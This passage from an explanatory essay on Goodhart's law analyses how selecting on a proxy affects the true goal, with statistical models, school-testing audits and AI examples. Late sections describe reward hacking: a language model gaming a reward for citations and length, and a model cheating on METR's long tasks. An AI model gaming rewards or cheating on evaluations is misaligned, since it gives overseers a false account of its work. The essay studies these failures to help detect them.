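One measure of a proxy's informativeness is the share of the variance in G explained by the best possible guess of G from M. This share is 6.6 per cent among the normal schools above three standard deviations, zero among the exponential schools above 1, and 100 per cent at every threshold in the teaching-hours example.

The square of the correlation equals this share only when the best guess is a straight-line function of M, as it is with normal distributions. Otherwise the correlation can understate the information in a proxy, and in the teaching-hours example it captures none of that information. A correlation of zero can mean that the proxy is useless or that it predicts the goal perfectly but along a curve. Plotting G against M for a sample of cases will usually show which.

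### Independent errors and the baseline

In the normal and exponential examples, D was independent of G, so knowing how much a school's pupils had learned would not have helped the ministry estimate the error in the school's score. Selection never lowered mean learning below the baseline in either example. It cannot do so with any distribution, provided that D is independent of G, the average of G is finite and some cases pass the threshold.

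To prove it, write s(g) for the probability that a case with goal value g passes. It passes if D is greater than m − g. A higher g lowers the amount of luck required, and independence means that the supply of luck is the same for everyone, so s(g) never falls as g rises. Writing E for an average over all cases, the mean of G among those that pass is

E[G × s(G)] / E[s(G)].

Now draw two cases at random, with goal values G₁ and G₂. Whichever has the higher goal value has at least as high a chance of passing, so

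(G₁ − G₂) × (s(G₁) − s(G₂)) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and averaging over all possible pairs gives

2 E[G × s(G)] − 2 E[G] × E[s(G)] ≥ 0.

Dividing by 2 E[s(G)] shows that the mean of G among the cases that pass is at least the baseline, E[G]. The same argument covers any rule under which a higher M never reduces a case's chance of selection, such as taking the highest scorer of a hundred or holding a lottery weighted towards high scores. The result is about averages, so the ministry can still pick a bad school by bad luck.

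The proof allows the mean to rise and then fall as the threshold increases, as long as it doesn't fall below the baseline. This can happen when D has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. If G is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but D exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1, then mean learning among the selected schools is m/(2m − 1) for any threshold m of 1.1 or more.

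| Threshold m | Schools kept | Correlation of G and M among them | Mean G among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | −0.30 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | −0.11 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | −0.04 | 0.56 |

The mean peaks at about 0.92, when the ministry keeps roughly the top 8 per cent. As the threshold rises further, the mean falls back towards 0.50, which is what the ministry would get by choosing at random.

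With exponential errors, the best possible school (G = 1) is about 22,000 times as likely to pass as the worst (G = 0), at any threshold from 1 upwards. With the heavy-tailed errors, its advantage shrinks as the threshold rises. It is 1,331 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 1.1, eight times as likely at 2 and only a third more likely at 11. Any school needs enormous luck to score 11, so one point of learning hardly matters. With normal errors, the advantage grows as the threshold rises. In the first example, a school one standard deviation better than average is 14 times as likely as an average school to pass a cut-off of two standard deviations, and 54 times as likely to pass a cut-off of three.

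The correlation becomes negative in the heavy-tailed case because errors above a large minimum tend to exceed it by a lot. Among schools that needed an error of at least m − g to pass and did pass, the average error is 1.5 times that minimum. The worst schools need the largest errors, so those that pass tend to pass by the widest margins.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this return to the baseline for a wide class of distributions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper mainly about penalties that keep a trained model close to its starting point. The main conditions are that the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail. They call the result catastrophic, although in this setting it is no worse than not selecting at all. They also prove that if the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, then strict enough selection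 raises the mean of the goal above any given level.

The goal can have a heavy tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between the measure and the goal among top cases approaches 1. For example, if a few schools are extraordinary and errors are modest by comparison, those schools get the highest scores.

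They also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be. The fraction of cases kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between proxy and goal. This means keeping at least about half of all cases when the correlation is 0.9, and about 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Following the rule would forgo useful selection. In the heavy-tailed example the limit is 30 per cent, although stricter selection still helps until about 8 per cent. With normal errors stricter selection always helps, as they recognise. An ordinary correlation contains almost no information about tails, so it cannot determine a safe limit by itself.

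### Two meanings of "strong"

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguish four outcomes by what happens as the threshold approaches the highest possible value of M.

| Outcome | Correlation among selected cases | Mean of the goal among selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches the goal's maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches the goal's maximum |
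| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches the goal's minimum |

The normal example is benign, because the correlation disappears while mean learning grows without limit. The exponential example is weak, because mean learning levels off at 0.90. The teaching-hours example is strong, because mean learning falls to zero as the threshold approaches four hours.

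El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used some of these words differently in 2024. They called Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among the top cases is near zero, strong when that correlation is negative, and "infinite" when the mean of the goal falls without limit. The heavy-tailed example is strong by their definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but weak by the 2025 definition, because mean learning returns to 0.50, well above its minimum of 0.

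Neither set of names refers to the baseline. The 2025 category "weak" includes the exponential example, where selection raises learning from 0.50 to 0.90 and keeps it there. It also includes the heavy-tailed example, where the whole gain eventually disappears, and it would include a case that ended somewhat below the baseline. Read literally, the definition of "weak" also covers every "strong" outcome. Someone deciding whether to use a proxy at all needs the comparison with the baseline more than the label.

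The ambiguity matters for arguments about AI. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, combine the two papers and describe the strong regime as one where the correlation is negative and further optimisation lowers the expected goal. They consider this a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a discrepancy between what developers want and what they train for is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. But a negative correlation and a falling mean need not occur together, as the teaching-hours example shows. And if the discrepancy is independent of the goal, even a very heavy tail only brings the goal back to where it started. Maier and colleagues also argue that optimisation will sacrifice whatever a proxy leaves out in return for small gains in the proxy. This means that the discrepancy depends on the goal, and the case for harm below the baseline requires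 that dependence.

### What dependence can do

In this model, selecting on a proxy can lower the goal's mean below its baseline only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. The discrepancy does depend on the goal in the teaching-hours example. If M and G are on a common scale, D = M² − 3M, and the schools with the longest hours have a large discrepancy and little learning.

Dependence does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the case where G and D are both normal and may be correlated with each other. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of D and c for their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. When both average zero, the mean of G among cases above a high threshold m is approximately

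m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the multiplier is 0.80 when G and D are independent. It drops to 0.73 when c is 0.2 and rises to 0.94 when c is −0.2. A negative covariance raises the multiplier because good schools tend to get scores that are too low.

If the discrepancy varies more than the goal, a negative covariance can cause harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that a is greater than b. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and choosing schools with higher scores means choosing worse schools. But the correlation between G and M across all schools is then already −0.35, so anyone who checked the proxy against the goal before using it would notice the problem.

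An example adapted from a footnote by Kwa and colleagues shows a less visible form of dependence. Let learning follow a standard normal distribution, and suppose the test is exact for every school except those between one and two standard deviations below average. In those schools, markers make normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The test is then unbiased at every level of learning, the errors have no heavy tails, and the correlation between learning and scores is 0.80.

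| Keep schools scoring above | Share of schools kept | Mean G among them |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.05% | −0.97 |

Moderate selection works well, but strict selection produces a shortlist of mostly weak schools that were lucky with their markers, because a score above 4 is more likely to come from a weak school's luck than from a school that is truly that good. This is harm from the baseline. Checking the average error or the overall correlation would not have revealed it, but auditing the top few hundred scores would have.

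In the original footnote, the erratic schools are those within one standard deviation of the average. Kwa and colleagues state that the mean of the goal returns to 0 under extreme selection. It actually approaches 1, the upper edge of that band, because the erratic schools there need the least luck to score highly. They are still right that light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of the goal do not guarantee that the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

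Dependence can also combine with heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi let G follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and suppose that D tends to be larger when G is smaller. Under one version of their assumptions, the mean of G among cases with M above 20 is about 0.0025. In this example, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. The mean of the goal then falls without limit as selection tightens. Both pairs of researchers chose their distributions to prove that such outcomes are possible, and neither offers evidence of how common they are.

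Some indirect evidence suggests that dependence matters in practice. In earlier experiments, language models trained against reward models, which predict human judgments, eventually declined in quality. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two publicly available reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Independent light-tailed errors should not cause such a decline, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because outputs that earn undeserved reward also have features that people dislike. They allow for other explanations, including that the earlier reward models had heavier tails.

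The model assumes the dependence without explaining where it comes from. One source is competition for limited resources, as when time spent on mathematics reduces the time left for history. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, have begun to classify the possible causes, distinguishing three causal structures that can link a goal to a proxy. In one, a hidden common factor influences both.

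### From choosing options to changing them

All of this describes selection among schools whose learning and scores are already fixed. Once the scores affect head teachers' pay, schools respond, and the distributions of G and D can both change. In the earlier example, when every school narrowed its curriculum, learning fell by five points everywhere even though the ministry had not selected any schools. The independence result does not rule out this harm, because it compares the selected schools with the average of a population that stays the same.

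One way to extend the model is to treat whole policies as the options and let G include people's responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever it has already shown them. The proxy is an estimate of user satisfaction that understates this effect. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal value was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy value had a goal value of only 986. That is a large loss compared with the best choice, but they do not report the average across all settings, so we cannot tell whether the result was below the baseline. They present the simulation as suggestive rather than as evidence about real systems.

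Extending the model in this way makes it harder to apply before a policy is introduced, because designers usually have data only on how people behaved without the policy and so cannot know how the discrepancies will be distributed afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions that it will actually guide. A correlation measured when those pressures were weaker is limited evidence that the proxy will work under them.

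The two quantities are still worth measuring when a system does respond. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked both while training a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The correlation between this reward and correctness stayed near zero during training, so the proxy had little information to lose. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 7.2 per cent.

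The main cause was a drop in properly formatted answers, from 90 per cent before training to 10.9 per cent afterwards, rather than worse legal reasoning. The model's responses had grown to the maximum length the experimenters allowed, which often cut off the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself, and suggest testing it again with a higher limit.

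How much harm this training did depends on the goal. It severely damaged accuracy, but Sahoo and Shenk also used a score that gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. That score works out at about 0.10 on the test questions before training and 0.03 afterwards. It fell much less than accuracy because the trained model gave far fewer wrong answers as well as far fewer right ones. A lawyer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer this score.

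## How a measure loses its information, and how to detect it

Most proxies carry some information when people adopt them, unlike the reward in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment. A ministry, for example, is unlikely to pay head teachers according to a score it thinks is meaningless. A proxy can lose this information when people manipulate it to different degrees, when they learn its contents in advance, or when decisions based on it in turn affect it. A correlation can also vanish without any failure, because a policy is working well.

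### Uneven manipulation

If every school inflates its scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, as in the narrowing example at the start. But when some schools inflate their scores more than others, a high score could reflect either good teaching or a lot of drilling.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem mathematically. Each person in the model has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the action above that level. As the rewards for a high action grow, or as manipulation gets easier, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

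A simplified version with schools shows why. Let G be a school's learning, which is also the score it would get without any drilling. Each point of inflation brings the school a benefit of s, the stakes. Inflating the score by a points costs a²/(2g), where g is the school's gaming ability. The school stops when the next bit of inflation would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at a = s × g. Its score is therefore

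M = G + s × g.

If g is the same everywhere, all schools inflate by the same amount and the correlation between M and G stays at 1, however high the stakes. Now suppose g varies independently of learning, with a standard deviation half that of learning.

| Stakes (s) | Correlation of score with learning | Correlation of score with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
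| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

At the highest stakes in the table, the score mainly measures how good a school is at raising scores. Lowering the stakes would make the scores more informative, but subtracting the average inflation from every score would not, because the ministry still wouldn't know which schools had inflated most.

The damage also depends on which schools inflate their scores. If the schools with the most learning were also the best at drilling, scores could still rank schools correctly, however high the stakes. But in the drilling example, the weakest school drilled most. Schools can also differ in motive, since a threat to close the worst ones gives a school near the bottom a strong reason to drill and a school near the top almost none.

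Frankel and Kartik also conclude that showing a measure to more observers can make it less informative for those who already use it. Suppose only the ministry sees schools' scores, and then a newspaper starts to print them. Parents learn something new, but a high score now also attracts pupils, so schools have more reason to inflate it and the ministry learns less from it than before.

### Exposure

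A test is usually a small sample from a large subject. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine that picks interns partly by the size of their vocabulary. It cannot test every word, so it tests 40. Someone then teaches each applicant those 40 words on the way to the test. Most applicants get high scores, and those who paid attention to the lesson beat those who did not, even if their vocabularies are smaller. This happens even though the 40 words were well chosen.

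Exposure to a test's content can destroy the information in its scores even when everyone gets the same exposure. Suppose one applicant knows 50 per cent of the words at the test's level of difficulty and another knows 70 per cent, and both learn the same leaked words. The last column below is a rough calculation, with ties settled by a coin toss.

| Words leaked, out of 40 | Expected score, weaker applicant | Expected score, stronger applicant | Chance that the stronger applicant comes out ahead |
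|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 28 | 97% |
| 20 | 30 | 34 | 91% |
| 30 | 35 | 37 | 82% |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The same leak adds more points to the weaker applicant's score, because the stronger one already knew more of the leaked words. Both applicants have learned a few words, but the magazine can no longer tell them apart by their scores.

Schools rarely get the exact questions in advance, but they can study old papers and teach what tends to come up. Koretz uses the term "score inflation" for a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency, and attributes it to cheating and to two legal practices, reallocation and coaching. Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the material the test covers. Pupils do learn that material, but it no longer represents the rest of the subject. Coaching means teaching small details of the test, such as how to eliminate wrong answers in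 multiple-choice questions. It can make scores overstate what pupils know even about the material on the test.

Both practices can also be useful. If a test shows that pupils are weak at algebra, their teachers should spend more time on it, and a few minutes' practice with an unfamiliar answer sheet can make a young child's score more accurate. Whether reallocation inflates scores depends on how important the neglected material is. Koretz therefore rejects the common belief that aligning a test with an official curriculum prevents inflation, because the test still covers only part of that curriculum.

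### Circularity

A central bank that wants to know where inflation is heading can look to professional forecasters and financial market prices. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines what happens when the bank uses these private forecasts to set policy.

In a simple version of the problem, forecasters can see that inflation will exceed the target by s percentage points if the bank does nothing. The bank cannot see s. It sees only f, the amount by which forecasters expect inflation to exceed the target after the bank has acted. For each point of f, it tightens policy enough to lower inflation by k points. Honest forecasters allow for this, so

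f = s − k × f, which gives f = s/(1 + k).

If s is 4 and k is 1, they forecast an overshoot of 2 points. If k is 9, they forecast 0.4. Both forecasts correctly predict actual inflation, but as k rises, the forecast varies less with the underlying pressure, which the bank needs to know. A bank that saw the forecast exactly could multiply 0.4 by 10 to recover the 4, but a real bank sees it with some error. Suppose the pressure has a standard deviation of 2 points and the error has a standard deviation of 0.25.

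| Strength of the bank's response (k) | Share of variation in the bank's reading that reflects real pressure | Standard deviation of inflation around the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 94% | 1.03 |
| 9 | 39% | 2.26 |

A moderate response to the forecasts roughly halves the swings in inflation, but a very strong response makes the swings larger than ignoring the forecasts would, because the bank is then reacting mostly to errors in its own readings.

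In the extreme case, the bank adjusts policy until the forecast exactly equals the target. The forecast then never moves, so the bank cannot learn from it how much to tighten. Without that information, the bank will usually miss the target, and honest forecasters will predict the miss. But a forecast cannot both equal the target and differ from it. Bernanke and Woodford find that such strict targeting is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts correctly allow for the policy that responds to them. Looser rules can instead allow more than one such equilibrium, so expectations may shift without any news.

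They conclude that private forecasts may contain information useful to a central bank, but that the bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish that any central bank has made market forecasts uninformative, but it shows that a proxy can lose information about the pressure on prices without anyone trying to manipulate it.

### Successful control

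Economists use an analogy called Milton Friedman's thermostat to warn that two things can be uncorrelated even when one affects the other. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees. When it is 10 degrees outside, the boiler burns enough fuel to add 10 degrees, and when it is 0 degrees outside, enough to add 20. Fuel use varies a great deal over the winter, while the indoor temperature hardly changes, and the small changes that remain are unrelated to fuel use. A visitor who plotted fuel use against indoor temperature would find no correlation and might conclude that burning fuel does not heat the house.

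Money growth could lose its correlation with spending in the same way. If a central bank varied money growth to cancel every disturbance to spending, spending would be steady and the correlation would disappear, even though money still affected spending. Britain in the 1970s is not an example, because inflation there was far from steady. Similarly, if a ministry sends extra teachers to struggling schools and this brings them up to the average, the number of extra teachers will have no correlation with exam results, and the ministry could wrongly conclude that the policy is useless.

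Good control can remove a correlation, but a missing correlation is not evidence of good control, because unrelated quantities are also uncorrelated. The visitor can learn more by comparing the indoor temperature with the weather. If the boiler works, the house stays near 20 degrees on both cold and mild days, whereas without a working boiler it gets colder when the weather does. Turning the thermostat down for a day would be a more direct test.

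### Comparing the target with an audit measure

A ministry that suspects score inflation can compare the gain on the test that affects pay with the gain on an audit measure of the same subject, over the same years and for the same kind of pupils. Both gains should be in standard deviations of pupils' scores, since the tests may use different scales. If scores rise by 0.4 standard deviations on the first test and 0.1 on the audit, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations did not carry over.

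Pass rates are a poor way to compare trends on different tests. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pupil improves by 0.3 standard deviations, the pass rate rises by 12 percentage points when the pass mark is at the original average, but by only 1 point when it is two standard deviations below. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warn that people comparing American tests often confuse differences in trends with the effects of the chosen pass mark or scale.

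The audit has to suit the suspected problem. New multiple-choice questions on the usual topics would reveal that pupils had memorised old questions, but not that teachers had coached them in eliminating wrong answers or skipped the topics that never come up. Detecting the coaching requires a different question format, and detecting the skipped topics requires questions on them.

The audit also has to continue after the stakes rise. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a reference work for test specialists, endorses Koretz and Hamilton's argument that evidence of a test's validity from when little depended on it cannot justify using it for accountability. Comparing average gains is not enough either, because a change in the average, or the lack of one, doesn't show whether the ranking of schools has changed. The ministry should also check whether the schools that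 do well on one test do well on the other.

### Texas in the 1990s

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) made both comparisons. Pupils in Texas had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. Its results also affected teachers' and principals' performance evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions were very similar. The audit used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. Texan schools had little to gain from high NAEP scores.

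Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on the TAAS rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the gains in the rest of the country. The gap between black and white pupils narrowed sharply on the TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP. By 1998 it was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP.

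The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took the TAAS. They compared the results pupil by pupil and then school by school.

| Correlation between | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the other tests, in maths and science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS maths and the other maths test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS reading and the other maths test | 0.42 | 0.21 |
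| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Subsidised lunches and the other maths test | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Subsidised lunches and TAAS maths | −0.08 | 0.13 |

School averages on two tests usually correlate more strongly than individual pupils' scores, because a pupil's good or bad day matters less in an average. The other tests followed this pattern, but their correlation with the TAAS nearly vanished at the level of schools. The usual link between scores and poverty, measured by the share of pupils who received subsidised lunches, also nearly vanished on the TAAS. The schools with the lowest and the highest shares both did better on TAAS maths than those in between.

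Uneven preparation would explain this. If a school prepares all its pupils in the same way, their scores rise together and still show who is stronger within that school. But when some schools prepare much more than others, school averages stop showing which school has taught more. The correlations across pupils can persist because pupils in the same school differ so much, with differences between school averages making up only about 8 per cent of the variation in pupils' TAAS maths scores. Klein and colleagues also cite a survey in which teachers at low-performing schools reported more frequent test preparation.

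They consider intensive preparation plausible but did not measure it in these schools, and the schools were not a representative sample. With 20 schools, a correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.5. Even the top of that range is well below the correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 among the other tests. Some pupils had also reached the top of the TAAS scale, which could have made the ethnic gap look smaller than it was. This ceiling would not explain the large average gains, because it would have reduced them.

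### Kentucky in the same decade

Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools according to their results on its own test, KIRIS. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, December 1997) reported gains in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

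RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Koretz and Barron, compared KIRIS gains with other evidence of learning, and Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that found score inflation. *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, a critical account from the Hoover Institution, reports that Kentucky's average on the ACT, a college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s. The state's NAEP scores rose slightly in most categories, but by less than in other states. The ACT results alone are weak evidence, because not every pupil takes the exam and the mix of test-takers can change. NAEP is the better check, and its small gains suggest that Kentucky's pupils learned a little more in the tested subjects, but less than the KIRIS gains implied.

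### When the audit is noisy

An audit measure can itself be imprecise. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared changes on American state tests with changes on NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years and any period in which a state had changed its test. Across 628 pairs of two-year changes, state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations. In Texas in the 1990s, reading gains on the state test had exceeded those on NAEP by roughly 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations every two years.

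NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so a state's results depend partly on which pupils are sampled. Since 2015, real differences between states have accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation in measured NAEP changes. The typical error in a state's two-year change is 0.046 standard deviations, and an error twice that size would not be unusual. So a state whose scores on its own test rise by 0.1 standard deviations while its NAEP scores stay flat may have done nothing wrong.

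Inflated state tests still contain information. Since 2015, a state's true change on NAEP has had a correlation of about 0.61 with the change on its own test, compared with 0.57 with the measured change on NAEP itself. State tests assess almost every pupil, which compensates for much of their bias.

To use this information, reardon and colleagues shrink each state's result towards the average. State test scores rose by an average of 0.041 over two years, while NAEP scores fell by an average of 0.008. If one state's test scores rise by 0.141, which is 0.1 more than average, they add about 22 per cent of that excess (0.022) to the average NAEP change (−0.008) and estimate that the state's NAEP scores rose by 0.014.

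| Estimate of a state's true NAEP change, since 2015 | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The change on the state's own test, taken at face value | 0.087 |
| The same change minus the average bias | 0.072 |
| The measured NAEP change | 0.046 |
| The average NAEP change, for every state | 0.032 |
| The change on the state's own test, shrunk | 0.025 |
| Both tests combined | 0.022 |

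I have not taken the fourth figure from their table; it follows from their estimate of how much true NAEP changes vary.

 Guessing the average for every state therefore beats using either test unadjusted, and the state test improves on that guess only after shrinking.

Some of the extra gain on state tests may be real improvement rather than inflation, because a state test may follow the state's curriculum more closely than NAEP does and pupils may have improved on what it covers. Reardon and colleagues therefore describe the gap of 0.05 without assigning it a cause. The tests may also agree more closely than they appear to. If state scores contain errors from linking one year's test to the next, the true correlation could be as high as 0.87 under their most extreme assumption.

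### Why inflated scores do not show that learning fell

White fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test, TAAS, and 0.13 on the national test, NAEP. If NAEP is a fair measure of reading, their reading improved by 0.13 and TAAS overstated the gain by 0.18. Scores can be badly inflated whether pupils are learning more, the same or less than before.

The Texas data show no sign of a fall in reading or maths. Fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP rose more than they did nationally. Klein and colleagues also compared fourth-graders with eighth-graders four years later, which comes close to following the same children. White pupils gained 56 points in maths in Texas and 54 nationally, black pupils gained 50 in both, and Hispanic pupils gained 47 and 49. They caution that Texas had begun to exclude more pupils with disabilities from NAEP, and that more pupils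 were dropping out or repeating a year, all of which could have raised the averages.

These comparisons leave out subjects that neither test covered, such as history and music. Teachers in Texas reported spending especially large amounts of class time on test preparation, which leaves less time for other teaching in a school day of fixed length. An audit in reading and maths cannot show whether pupils lost more in the other subjects than they gained in those two.

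### Exposure and faulty tests in AI evaluation

AI developers compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, whose models compete on SWE-bench Verified, published an audit of it and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

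The audit found two defects. First, leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This exposure can raise a model's score without making it a better programmer. Second, some of the automatic tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found this defect in at least 59.4 per cent of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. Because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the other 362.

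Those tests rejected correct code from the beginning, so the benchmark was always less informative than it seemed. Using it as a target did not cause the fault. But the fault matters more as models improve. When a model fails 350 problems, its own errors probably explain most of the failures. When it fails only 100, faulty tests could explain as many as 82 of them, and small differences between leading models then mean little. Exposure to the original solutions can make this worse, because a model that remembers one can pass a test that would reject a different but correct solution.

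Testing a model on problems of similar difficulty written after its training would help to measure its exposure to the benchmark's problems. Programmers would need to check the tests for faults directly, since new problems could have faulty tests too. Neither defect is evidence that models became worse at programming. Finding that out would require measuring the quality of their work on tasks outside the benchmark.

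### When the model cheats

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a June 2026 post, METR gave estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

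To see how scoring could make such a difference, suppose that on the longest tasks available a model succeeds honestly 45 per cent of the time, cheats 20 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds less than half the time, so its horizon is shorter than those tasks. Counting cheating as success raises its success rate to 65 per cent, so its horizon must be longer than any task in the set. The evaluator then has to extrapolate, and a small change in the assumed trend can add many hours to the estimate. METR did not consider its June figures robust.

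Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. A company deciding whether to give the model a long task would want to know how often it finishes such work honestly, and the lower estimate is closer to that rate. But neither estimate shows whether training made the model worse at honest work. That would require comparing its honest results at different stages of training.

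## How optimising a proxy lowers the goal, and how to detect it

Competition for limited resources is the best-understood way in which optimising a proxy lowers the goal. If a school replaces history lessons with reading lessons, pupils may benefit from the first few replacements and lose from later ones, while the reading score can keep rising until no history lessons are left. Selecting for a high proxy can push the goal below its baseline only if the discrepancy between proxy and goal is statistically dependent on the goal, and competition for resources can create that dependence.

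### What happens to the features a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features that people value. The goal, U, rises with every feature, and so does a constraint function, C. Only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy rises with some of the features and does not depend on the rest. An optimiser changes the world step by step to push the proxy as high as possible.

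Their example is an algorithm that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the goal is the sum of all four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

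Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.5 each, which makes the goal 17. As the algorithm raises the proxy, the goal climbs to its maximum of 20, where all four features equal 5. When revenue and engagement reach 7, diversity and well-being have fallen to 1 each and the goal to 16. The algorithm finishes with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each, diversity and well-being at 0, and the goal at 14.1. This last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the goal by nearly 2.

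The trade gets worse because squaring makes each extra unit of a feature take more attention than the one before. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, giving up a little diversity frees enough attention for only about a seventh as much revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the amount of goal that a feature yields per unit of resource its "sensitivity". Moving resources into revenue always raises the proxy, but it raises the goal only while revenue has the higher sensitivity, and lowers it afterwards.

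They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so it would not have stopped there.

A feature at its floor is not necessarily a disaster, so their main theorem deals with how far the goal falls. It requires that, for every number u, the set of states with

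C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch out endlessly in any direction. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or make things worse than u. The set ignores the floors. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if optimising any proxy that omits a feature eventually brings the goal down to u or below, for any u, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. Diminishing returns to every feature, with a few technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

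The recommendation example does not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. The attention that diversity uses depends on its square, so making diversity negative would use up attention instead of freeing it. Pushing diversity below zero therefore gives the algorithm no advantage, and the goal falls no further than 14.1.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted features end up at their floors but makes two objections to the compactness condition. One is that the theorem describes what would happen if floors were low enough, and real floors may be higher. He illustrates this with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below zero, and a state is affordable if

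2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The table shows an optimiser's path from two starting points, assuming the optimiser gives up beauty only when it cannot raise happiness any other way.

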